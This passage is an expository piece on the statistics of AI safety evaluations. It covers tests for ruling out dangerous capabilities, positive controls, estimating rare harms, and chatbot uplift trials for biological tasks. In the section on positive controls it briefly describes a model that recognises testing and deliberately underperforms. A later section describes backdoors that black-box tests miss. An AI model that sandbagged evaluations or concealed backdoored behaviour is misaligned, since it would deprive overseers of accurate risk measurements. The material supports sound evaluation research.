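The significance level limits only how often a model with a success rate of 5% or more passes the 59-trial test. To calculate how often a safer model passes, the evaluator must specify that model's rate. If the rate is 1%, the model fails all 59 trials, and so passes the test, with probability 0.99^59, or about 0.55. About 45% of the time, the evaluator would be unable to claim that the capability is absent, even though the model's rate is a fifth of the threshold.

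Allowing a few successes helps, as long as the evaluator adds enough trials to keep the significance level at 5%:

| Rule for claiming absence | True rate 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% (p0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No successes in 59 trials | 94% | 55% | 30% | 9% | 4.8% |
| At most 1 in 93 trials | 99.6% | 76% | 44% | 11% | 5.0% |
| At most 2 in 124 trials | over 99.9% | 87% | 55% | 12% | 5.0% |

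Each entry is the chance of passing, so the four columns before the last give the test's power against four alternatives. The evaluator has to choose a row before testing. An evaluator who plans 59 trials but extends the test to 93 if there is one success will pass a model with a 5% success rate about 7.5% of the time.

For the rule that allows no successes, there is a convenient approximation:

power ≈ α^(true rate / p0)

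The chance of passing depends only on the ratio of the model's true rate to the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.2% has the same 55% chance of passing the 299-trial test for a threshold of 1%. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model needs a true rate about one-thirteenth of the threshold. A developer who expects the true rate to be only slightly below the threshold needs a much longer test. With a true rate of 4% and a threshold of 5%, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly 2,700 trials.

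*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a way of testing AI systems against a model of the conditions they will work in, and the tester must make this choice when planning the tests. The tester states three values: α, the acceptable chance of missing a real difference, and an allowed deviation from p0. The number of test cases follows from these and cannot be calculated without the deviation.

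### What 40 failures are evidence for

A likelihood ratio also depends on the alternative. A model with a true rate of 1% fails 40 times in a row with probability 0.99^40, and one with a rate of 5% does so with probability 0.95^40. The ratio is

(0.99 / 0.95)^40 ≈ 5.2

so the clean result favours 1% over 5% by 5.2 to 1. It favours 4% over 5% by only (0.96/0.95)^40, or about 1.5 to 1. The data are the same in both cases, and so is the p-value of 0.13.

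Zero successes in 40 attempts support a true success rate of zero more than any other alternative, because a rate of zero makes that result certain. The likelihood ratio of a zero rate to a 5% rate is 1/0.95^40, or 7.8, which is 1 divided by the p-value. The same relation holds whenever there are no successes. No result is more extreme than that, so the p-value is the probability of the observed result at p0. Goodman's complaint that p-values include the probabilities of results nobody observed therefore doesn't apply here.

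A run of 59 trials with no successes has a p-value of 0.048 against a success rate of 5%, and it can favour an alternative rate over 5% by up to 20.6 to 1. That is well above the maximum of 6.8 to 1 for an ordinary two-sided result at p = 0.05. But the run favours 4% over 5% by only 1.9 to 1, so a reader who sees "significantly below 5%" might wrongly imagine a harmless model. If a rate of 4% would be nearly as harmful as 5%, the evaluator should have chosen a lower threshold.

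### Underpowered findings of absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derived exact tests and power curves for this problem, along with a version that lets the evaluator stop early. Their complaint that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered makes sense given the table of sample sizes. If a model fails all 20 attempts, the p-value against the hypothesis that its success rate is at least 5% is 0.36. No result from 20 attempts could be stronger evidence of a low success rate, so if the policy claim implies a threshold of 5%, the evaluation could not have supported it, however safe the model was.

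Low power is an objection to a claim of absence only when the evaluators have not rejected any hypothesis. A model at the threshold would pass the 59-trial test less than 5% of the time, and the test's poor power against a success rate of 1% doesn't change that.

Low power does matter to someone looking at many models that passed. If half the models tested have a 5% rate and half have a 1% rate, about 8% of those that pass the 59-trial test have the 5% rate. The figure falls to about 5% with the 124-trial test, because more of the models with the 1% rate pass.

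### When harm is rare

Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the likelihood ratio to tests that count harmful outputs instead of successes. Kaur compares a rate of concern, p, with an acceptable rate of half that, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. A clean result favours the lower rate by

((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^n

which is close to e^(np/2) when p is small. The evidence therefore depends on np, the number of harmful outputs that one would expect at the rate of concern. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 adversarial prompts. At a rate of 1% one would expect about five harmful outputs, so it's informative when there are none. At 0.01% one would expect 0.05, and a clean result is almost certain at either rate.

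Converting Kaur's figures for 520 prompts from bits into odds gives:

| Rate of concern, compared with half of it | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Lower rate, 13.7 to 1 | Lower rate, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% | Lower rate, 3.7 to 1 | Lower rate, 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | Lower rate, 1.3 to 1 | Higher rate, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | Lower rate, 1.03 to 1 | Higher rate, 1.95 to 1 |
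| 0.001% | Lower rate, 1.003 to 1 | Higher rate, 1.99 to 1 |

A harmful output is twice as probable at the higher rate, so it favours that rate by 2 to 1, but the 519 harmless outputs favour the lower rate. As harm becomes rarer, the harmless outputs provide less evidence for the lower rate, and the overall ratio for a sample with one harmful output approaches 2.

The two results are equally informative, in opposite directions, when the rate of concern is about

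ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the rate of concern. With r = 0.5 and 520 prompts, this crossing rate is 0.133%. There, a clean result favours the lower rate by about 1.4 to 1, and one harmful output favours the higher rate by the same amount. Below the crossing rate, one failure outweighs a clean result. Above it, Kaur concludes, the clean result is the stronger evidence, so people who dismiss safety benchmarks as worthless are wrong.

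The conclusion is right about benchmarks, but the comparison is less favourable than it sounds. In the first two rows of the table, one harmful output also favours the lower rate, because a model at the higher rate would usually have produced several. Kaur notes that this happens at rates above twice the crossing rate. The rate of concern must therefore be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to count against the model and a clean result to outweigh it. Above that range, both results are reassuring, the clean one more so.

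The table compares two nonzero rates. Whether a model can ever produce some output is a separate question. Kaur warns against mixing the two questions. Doing so could make one failure look about eighteen times as informative as a clean result, when the fair figure at a rate of 0.1% is 1.7 times.

An evaluator can use these formulas to check in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. A clean result favours half the rate of concern over the full rate by 10 to 1 if the benchmark has at least 458 prompts for a rate of concern of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1%, or 46,049 for 0.01%. AdvBench is large enough for the 1% rate but far too small for the other two. The required numbers are about one and a half times those in the earlier table because it is harder to distinguish a rate from half of itself than to rule it out at the 5% level.

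### Positive controls

Forty failures are poor evidence of absence if the evaluator's tools would have prevented any model from succeeding.

Kaur therefore replaces the model's harm rate with two properties of the evaluation procedure. The first, q1, is the probability that one run of the procedure draws out the harmful behaviour if the model poses the elevated risk. The second, q0, is the same probability if the model's risk is acceptable. It can be well above zero if, for example, the grader is lenient or the prompts give away most of the answer. A clean result in n independent runs favours acceptable risk by

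((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))^n

If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, a single clean run gives a ratio of 9 to 1. A benchmark comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to reach the same ratio. If q1 and q0 are both 0.9, a clean run provides no evidence, because the procedure was equally likely to fail on either kind of model. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.85, five clean runs give a ratio of 7.6 to 1, which is less than one run gives in the first case. Kaur chose these values for illustration, but they show why readers can't judge the strength of a clean result from an attack success rate, which measures only q1.

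The ratio assumes that runs are independent. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each in response to the previous reply, has completed only one run. To get a second run, someone has to start again without using what the first run revealed.

To estimate q1, the evaluator runs the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If the procedure fails on the control as well, a clean result on the new model is no evidence about its ability. If it succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the estimate of q1 is 0.9, but with only 20 runs the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.72. With q1 at that bound and q0 still at 0.1, one clean run favours acceptable risk by about 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

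An older model can serve as a control if somebody else has already shown what it can do. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests and the older Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already obtained a score of 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic's procedure had missed more than half of what the older model could do, so the newer model's score was weak evidence of a limit on its abilities. The post also describes cyber tests by Meta on which performance rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers improved the elicitation. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities was correct, according to the post, but its tests didn't establish this.

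A positive control can mislead if the new model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Unless the control does the same, its result won't reveal this, so the evaluator will overestimate q1 for the new model and give the clean result too much weight.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* builds a similar idea into a model of testing over time. It orders tests by the level of danger they can detect and assigns a sensitivity to each level. If the sensitivity is a constant r and an AI model is a distance d above the danger threshold, the tests miss the crossing with probability e^(−rd). This probability is about 5% when rd is 3, as in the rule of three, and 37% when rd is 1. The highest level the tests detect is therefore usually an underestimate, and calculating the size of the error requires the sensitivity, which is hard to estimate in such a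 young field, according to the paper.

The same reasoning applies to evidence from outside the laboratory. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agrees with that conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models but calls the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR relies partly on its own evaluations and partly on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. That lack of reports is also a clean result, from a great many uncontrolled trials. Its value depends on q1, here the chance that somebody would have noticed and said so publicly. That chance is probably high for something as conspicuous as automating an entire field, and much lower for a crime that the people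 responsible want to hide.

A good positive control still checks only one part of the argument. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into choosing a measure of risk, building a proxy task, eliciting the model's best performance on it, and extrapolating from the proxy to the risk. The binomial test allows for chance variation in the third step, and a positive control helps show whether the elicitation worked. Neither can show that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one.

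### Whether any benchmark can rule out rare harms

Kaur also derives an impossibility result. Let N be the largest number of trials that anyone can afford. A clean result can favour half the rate of concern by a factor of F only if the rate of concern is above about

2 ln F / N

With N = 100,000 and F = 2, this is about 1.4 in 100,000. For a rarer harm, even the largest affordable benchmark can't shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur says that if a kind of harm is this rare, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence, but doesn't claim that any particular kind is.

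The algebra is correct, but its practical use depends on whether its assumptions hold, including the budget of 100,000 samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions, or more than three million answers for each of five small open models. So 100,000 is not a natural limit for short answers scored by a computer, though it would be an excessive number of long hacking attempts. The three million answers measure the rates for those 313 questions precisely, but they provide much less information about other questions because they are not independent draws from everything a user might ask.

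The result also assumes a fixed scoring rule. A stricter grader that counts borderline answers as harmful will find a higher rate, and a benchmark of the same size may be able to rule that rate out. Kaur thinks this is the only way to test for a rare harm with a passive benchmark. If no borderline answers appear, that is good evidence that harmful ones are rare too. If some do appear, the benchmark result is no longer enough by itself, because the evaluator has to work out what fraction of them would be truly harmful.

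Kaur's most important assumption is that trials are approximately independent and have the same rate. A skilled attacker learns from each attempt, so they might find a rare failure much sooner than someone sending random prompts. Kaur calls this the most important open question about the result, and says the boundary would move if adaptive methods needed far fewer than 1/p trials to find a harm of rate p.

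*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that is dangerous only in a hidden set of situations, which make up a small fraction ε of the test inputs. If the evaluator tries m inputs, the chance of missing all of these situations is (1 − ε)^m, or about 90% for 100,000 inputs and an ε of one in a million. The paper proves that choosing inputs adaptively doesn't remove this problem, but that examining the model's internal workings can.

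That proof works because the model's answers are indistinguishable from a safe model's until the evaluator hits one of the hidden situations, so the evaluator learns nothing from a miss. A planted backdoor might behave this way. In ordinary models, a refusal is often informative, because the model may have given some probability to a harmful answer before refusing, and that probability can be measured.

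### Estimating how often rare outputs occur

Newer methods get around the impossibility result by using the probabilities that a model assigns to its outputs, whereas Kaur's calculation uses only a count of harmful outputs.

Angell and colleagues first showed that harmful answers are often rare rather than absent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the 313 questions when it answered each once, always choosing the most probable next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An AI judge scored the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would appear to have a harmful answer even if there were none. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the questions, so it probably wrongly flagged fewer than one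 safe answer in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the change. This is called importance sampling. Each harmful answer gets the weight

probability of the answer in the original model / probability of the answer in the unsafe version

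and each harmless answer gets zero. The average weight is an estimate of the original model's harm rate. For example, suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as probable there as in the original. Out of 500 answers, about 250 would be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The average is 250 / (500 × 5,000), or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers at all in 500 attempts.

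In the experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for rates of around one in 10,000. Its estimates for much rarer outputs are harder to trust. For one question, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which no check using 10,000 samples could confirm. If the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, a small sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. The method needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

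The estimated harm rate depended heavily on wording. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's rate was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19%. Finding no harmful responses to one wording, however many trials are run, may therefore be very weak evidence of how the model will respond to a user who asks the same thing differently.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackled this variation between questions. For each question, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of questions increases. If Q(n) is the level that only one question in n exceeds, their method assumes that, for large n,

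ln(−ln Q(n)) falls in a straight line as ln n rises

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in a small evaluation and extend it. Suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. A tenfold increase in questions has then shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will shrink to 2.67 for one question in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 questions will produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although probably none of the first 1,000 would have produced it if each were tried once.

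The researchers tested this on questions meant to draw out instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the worst-case forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, but 34% is still a high rate because underestimates are the dangerous error here.

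Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out all other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key words also gave accurate forecasts. Angell and colleagues present their method as a way to get better elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. They estimated harm rates for 30% of 7,725 reworded questions and used those rates to predict fairly accurately how high the harm rate would be for the worst of the remaining questions.

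These results weaken the practical lesson of Kaur's theorem, because an evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can learn something about harms too rare to appear in a benchmark of practical size. They don't refute the theorem itself, since they use information that it excludes. They also rely on different assumptions. The binomial test guarantees its error rate if the trials are independent and have the same success rate, whereas a forecast is accurate only if the straight line continues beyond the data and future questions resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues extended their line by at most three orders of magnitude, and they point out that attackers may adapt their questions to the model.

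Both methods are also better suited to measuring what a model will do than what it can do. To find out whether a model can write a working attack plan when its safety training doesn't stop it, an evaluator can test the unsafe version directly and count the successes.

### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. Whether they need a multiple-comparison correction depends on what they intend to claim.

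Suppose a developer runs 59 trials for each of five capabilities and will claim that all five are absent only if the model fails every trial. The null hypothesis for this joint claim is that at least one capability is present, with a success rate of 5% or more. If that is true, the model will fail all 59 trials for that capability less than 5% of the time. The other four tests can only make a false claim less likely, because a success in any of them also prevents the claim. The developer therefore doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, even if the five tests aren't independent of each other.

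A developer who tests five capabilities and reports each separately could make a false claim about any of them. If the model has all five capabilities at exactly the threshold rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one clean result is 1 − (1 − 0.0485)^5, or about 22%. Bonferroni's correction lowers α for each test to 0.01, so each capability needs 90 clean trials instead of 59.

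If a developer runs the joint test and only four of the five results are clean, it can't report those four without a correction, because they would be separate claims. If all five are clean, the developer can list them individually, because the 5% limit already covers the whole list.

Testing the joint claim has less power than testing a single capability. If the true rate is 1% for every capability, a model has only about a 5% chance of recording no successes in all five 59-trial tests. If each test instead allows up to two successes in 124 trials, the model passes all five about half the time. A developer making the joint claim therefore needs more trials for each capability, even though α stays the same.

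Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for evaluating several capabilities, Bonferroni's and one based on a test by R. J. Simes. In its basic form, Simes's test orders the m p-values from smallest to largest and rejects if any of them is no greater than its position times α/m. But rejection shows only that the model lacks at least one of the m capabilities, so it can't reassure someone worried about a particular one. If five tests each give p = 0.048, Bonferroni's correction supports no claim about any individual capability, Simes's test supports only the claim that the model lacks at least one, and the joint rule supports the claim that it lacks all five.

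When the claims are separate, correcting for multiple tests can cause real effects to be missed. In simulations from *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), three of 20 outcomes had real effects, and tests using Bonferroni's correction detected only about 1.3 of the three on average. In tests of absence, the missed effects would be capabilities that the model lacks but the developer can't certify as absent.

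*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), a paper on commercial product experiments, still recommends Bonferroni's method. The advantage of more powerful corrections largely depends on including only the right tests. Bonferroni's method also gives confidence intervals that are valid for every measure at once. A developer who wants to publish an upper bound for each of five capabilities, with 95% confidence that all five bounds are correct, can calculate each at the 99% level. For 59 clean trials, that raises the bound from 5.0% to 7.5%.

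## Testing whether a model helps people carry out a dangerous task

A model that can't finish a dangerous task by itself may still help someone who couldn't otherwise do it. Evaluators measure this help with uplift trials, usually choosing at random who gets the model. Both groups normally have internet access, because evaluators want to know what the model adds to it.

Testing whether a model helps people is harder than testing one model against a threshold. The success rates with and without the model are both unknown, so chance affects both estimates. People also vary in skill, and each participant requires hours or weeks of pay and supervision, so an evaluator can't easily recruit another thousand. Most uplift trials have therefore been small, and many have found "no significant difference", a result that may be as consistent with a doubling of people's chances of success as with no effect.

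### Two studies from January 2024

In January 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published a study of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 people with a student's knowledge of the subject. Half of each group had the internet and GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), and the other half had only the internet, which made four groups of 25. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written tasks. Graders who didn't know who had used the model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult people found it.

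With GPT-4, experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI ran a separate one-sided t-test for every measure, task and group, and applied the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. No difference was significant. OpenAI then counted the people who scored at least 8 for accuracy, the threshold that Righetti discussed. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again no difference was significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

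"At most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant test doesn't provide. To support that limit, OpenAI would have had to show that the data exclude anything larger than a mild effect, for example with a confidence interval. OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects, and that missing a real risk may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND study in which twelve teams of three each had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Experts in biology and security rated the plans, and RAND combined their ratings into a viability score from 1 to 9. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52 (p = 0.64). RAND concluded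 that chatbots at the time could not help with planning such attacks.

A 95% interval for the effect of a chatbot, calculated from the twelve scores in the report, runs from 1.25 points worse to 0.80 points better. The upper end is nearly a quarter of the internet-only average. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 1.4 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

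RAND found that none of the plans, made with or without a chatbot, was good enough for an attacker to build on. This is better evidence than the p-value, and it supports a claim about what these teams could do with the models of summer 2023. But if a task is so hard that everyone fails, a trial can't show much difference between the groups. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' lack of expertise, or the design itself, could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous.

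They also think that team composition mattered more than access to a chatbot. An extra team, skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24. This seems to be mainly because its members read the academic literature carefully. Their plan also skipped the formal review, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Twelve teams are too few to isolate the chatbot's effect when teams differ this much.

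### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI noted in a footnote to its accuracy results that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and so made no correction.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have relied on this test. Bonferroni's correction guards against making many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reporting whichever one is significant. But OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a chatbot makes people more accurate. In Marcus's view, OpenAI had done the opposite of hunting for a significant result, probably by accident, by applying a needless correction that made a real risk look insignificant.

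The correction for multiple tests may have been very strict. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, and correcting for all of them would lower the significance level from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people on each side, a t-test at that level has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people), compared with about 0.7 at the 0.05 level.

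OpenAI offered little defence of the correction, and stressed that such methods were designed to limit false positives. But the correction can be defended, because if GPT-4 had no effect, 50 uncorrected tests would still produce two or three significant results on average. OpenAI could also have totalled completeness, innovation or time instead of accuracy, and it didn't name any of the five measures as the main one in its account. Corrections are meant to allow for cases where an analyst sees all the results and then picks the total that is significant.

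Testing each task separately and testing the total score can both be valid, and which is better depends on the alternative hypothesis. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores on every task by half a standard deviation, and scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.3. A test of the total at the 0.05 level would detect this about 84% of the time, compared with about 8% for a test of one task at the 0.001 level. If GPT-4 instead helped enormously with one task and not at all with the other four, the separate tests would be more likely to detect the effect.

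A chatbot that helps people find and organise information would probably help a little with everything, so Marcus's test suited the question better. A reasonable compromise would have been to correct for ten tests, one on the total for each measure in each group. OpenAI's footnote gives no p-value, so readers can't tell whether the accuracy result would still have been significant after that correction.

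Marcus's own calculation is less convincing. He noted that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks and compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five comparisons aren't independent. If the more capable experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task.

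He also objected that a null result proves nothing, since one can only reject a null hypothesis, and that the sample was small and a larger one would probably have settled the matter. Walsh (2024), reviewing both studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also pointed out that the same differences might have been significant with many more participants. Walsh noticed too that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so somebody who got everything else right could score about as low as somebody who got nothing right. Scoring like this adds noise and makes a real effect harder to detect.

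### One expert in 25 against four in 25

In OpenAI's table, 1 of 25 experts reached the threshold on one task with only the internet, compared with 4 of 25 with GPT-4. Marcus read this result as showing that experts were four times as likely to succeed with GPT-4.

Fisher's exact test is suited to such small numbers. It takes as given that five of the 50 experts succeeded. If GPT-4 made no difference, any five experts were equally likely to be the successful ones. The probability that at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group is

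[C(25,4) × C(25,1) + C(25,5)] / C(50,5) = 369,380 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.174

The spreadsheet formula =1-HYPGEOM.DIST(3,25,5,50,TRUE) gives the same number. Doubling it to allow for differences in either direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.35. OpenAI instead used Barnard's exact test, which gives a somewhat lower p-value here, but still above 0.05.

The observed difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval (by Newcombe's method) from about −6 to +31 points. GPT-4 may therefore have slightly reduced the experts' chances of success, or it may have raised them by as much as 31 points. The likelihood ratio is just as inconclusive. The best-fitting success rates, 4% without GPT-4 and 16% with it, make the result only 2.9 times as probable as a 10% rate in both groups does.

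The test was unlikely to settle the question. If the true success rates were 4% and 16%, Fisher's test with 25 people per group would be significant only about 11% of the time. With one success in the internet-only group, the GPT-4 group would have needed seven for a significant result. For 80% power, the trial would need about 95 people per group by the usual approximation, or around 110 for Fisher's test.

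Marcus was right that nobody should find this result reassuring, but the fourfold figure is nearly useless as an estimate. He chose it after seeing the results for every task, so it probably exaggerates the true effect.

### A trial with 153 novices

Marcus wanted a larger follow-up with a single test, fixed in advance and uncorrected. The 153-person laboratory experiment that CSIS describes later came close, although it recruited novices instead of experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 people only the internet. Righetti, who had criticized OpenAI's earlier tests, was a senior author. The participants had at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five harmless tasks that stood in for a more worrying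 procedure.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to succeed, and calculated that 75 people per group would give 90% power. Only five of the 76 people with just the internet (6.6%) and four of the 77 with chatbots (5.2%) succeeded. The one-sided p-value for a benefit from chatbots was 0.759.

| Comparison on the main outcome | Observed | 95% interval |
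| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Difference in success rates | −1.4 points | −9.9 to +6.9 points |

Hong and colleagues report the ratio, and Newcombe's method gives the difference. The data exclude the 21.6-point improvement that the researchers had planned for and a tripling of the success rate, but not a doubling. They are also compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to a quarter. The upper limits for the ratio and the difference are consistent, even though 2.62 times 6.6% would be a rise of nearly 11 points. A ratio that high is plausible mainly if the true internet-only rate is well below 6.6%, which would make the rise in points smaller.

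The researchers describe the trial as underpowered. At the observed internet-only rate, it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling, so a non-significant result was likely even if chatbots doubled the odds. The low power doesn't change which effects the table rules out, because the interval already reflects the small number of successes.

Nine successes provide very little information, so Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model of all five tasks together. It assumes that chatbots' effects on different tasks are related, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others. People with chatbots had done better on four of the five tasks. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate is 1.42 times as high with chatbots as without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks as a sequence, the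 estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

These are Bayesian credible intervals, so under the model's assumptions each has a 95% probability of containing the ratio. The same model gives an 85.5% probability that chatbots help on a typical task. That figure depends on the prior and on the assumption that the tasks are alike, and Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. On this evidence, a modest benefit is more probable than none, but a doubling remains possible.

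The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate than the other group. This suggests that counting only finished tasks missed some of the chatbots' help, although the 21 results aren't independent evidence because the same people attempted all the steps.

The dispute over corrections also affects this trial. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks individually, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and that correcting would be too conservative. The result closest to significance was for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with chatbots and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the p-value was 0.025. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. Restricting the analysis to regular attenders also weakens the benefit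 of random assignment, because having a chatbot might affect who keeps coming. Hong and colleagues write that chatbots improved performance on this task, which is a little stronger than these results support.

Chatbots seem to help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the upper ends of Hong's intervals, but the tasks were very different. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since both models and users will improve.

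### Equivalence tests and the choice of a margin

To claim that a model adds little, an evaluator chooses the smallest uplift that would matter (the margin) and tries to reject the null hypothesis that the uplift is at least that large.

Medical researchers call this kind of one-sided test a non-inferiority test because they use it to show that a new drug isn't worse than an old one by more than the margin. In a safety evaluation, evaluators worry that people will do too well, so the margin is an upper limit on their improvement.

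An equivalence test sets a margin in both directions. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), requires the evaluator to reject both "the rate rises by at least the margin" and "the rate falls by at least the margin", each at the chosen significance level. With α = 0.05, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins.

Hong's trial was designed to look for a benefit and had no margin. But one can calculate what its main outcome would have supported for various margins (the p-values come from the same score method as the published interval, and are approximate because successes were so few):

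| Margin: success rate with chatbots, relative to without | p-value for an uplift at least this large | No uplift favoured over this uplift by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 0.16 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 times | 0.07 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 3 times | 0.014 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 5 times | 0.0006 | 39 to 1 |

At α = 0.05, the trial rules out any uplift of about 2.2 times or more. The published limit of 2.62 is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval. An evaluator who had chosen a margin of three in advance could have reported that chatbots did not triple novices' chances, but with a margin of two, the same data would have been inconclusive. Choosing three now because it gives a conclusive result would repeat the mistake that JudgeSense disclosed.

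Hong's trial excludes a tripling of the success rate, but it fails an equivalence test with a threefold margin in both directions, because the data don't quite exclude that chatbots cut the rate to a third (p is about 0.09). Somebody deciding whether to release a model has no reason to care about such a reduction, so the one-sided test is the better choice for a claim of safety. Equivalence tests are useful when a difference in either direction would matter, as when an evaluator wants to replace one version of a test with another.

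The margin is the stated alternative from the earlier debate. In an ordinary test of "no difference", evaluators use the size of a worrying uplift only when they calculate the power. A margin test uses that size to define the null hypothesis, so they can't compute the p-value without it. The last column of the table also depends on it. Whichever method evaluators use, they have to say how much uplift would worry them before a null result can reassure anybody.

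Evaluators also have to choose whether to set the margin as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. The harm from misuse depends on the number of extra successes, which suggests using percentage points. If 100 people made the attempt, a rise of seven points would mean seven more successes, whatever the success rate was without the model. But real attacks presumably succeed far less often than laboratory exercises, so a ratio measured in the laboratory may predict the effect on real attacks better than a difference would.

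Ruling out a small uplift requires a very large trial. If the true success rate were 6.6% in both groups, an evaluator would need roughly 70 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a fivefold increase, 370 for a doubling, and over 1,000 for a 50% increase. An easier task, on which perhaps a third of unaided people succeed, would require far fewer people but would resemble the real threat less.

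### A proposed standard, and the trials developers have run

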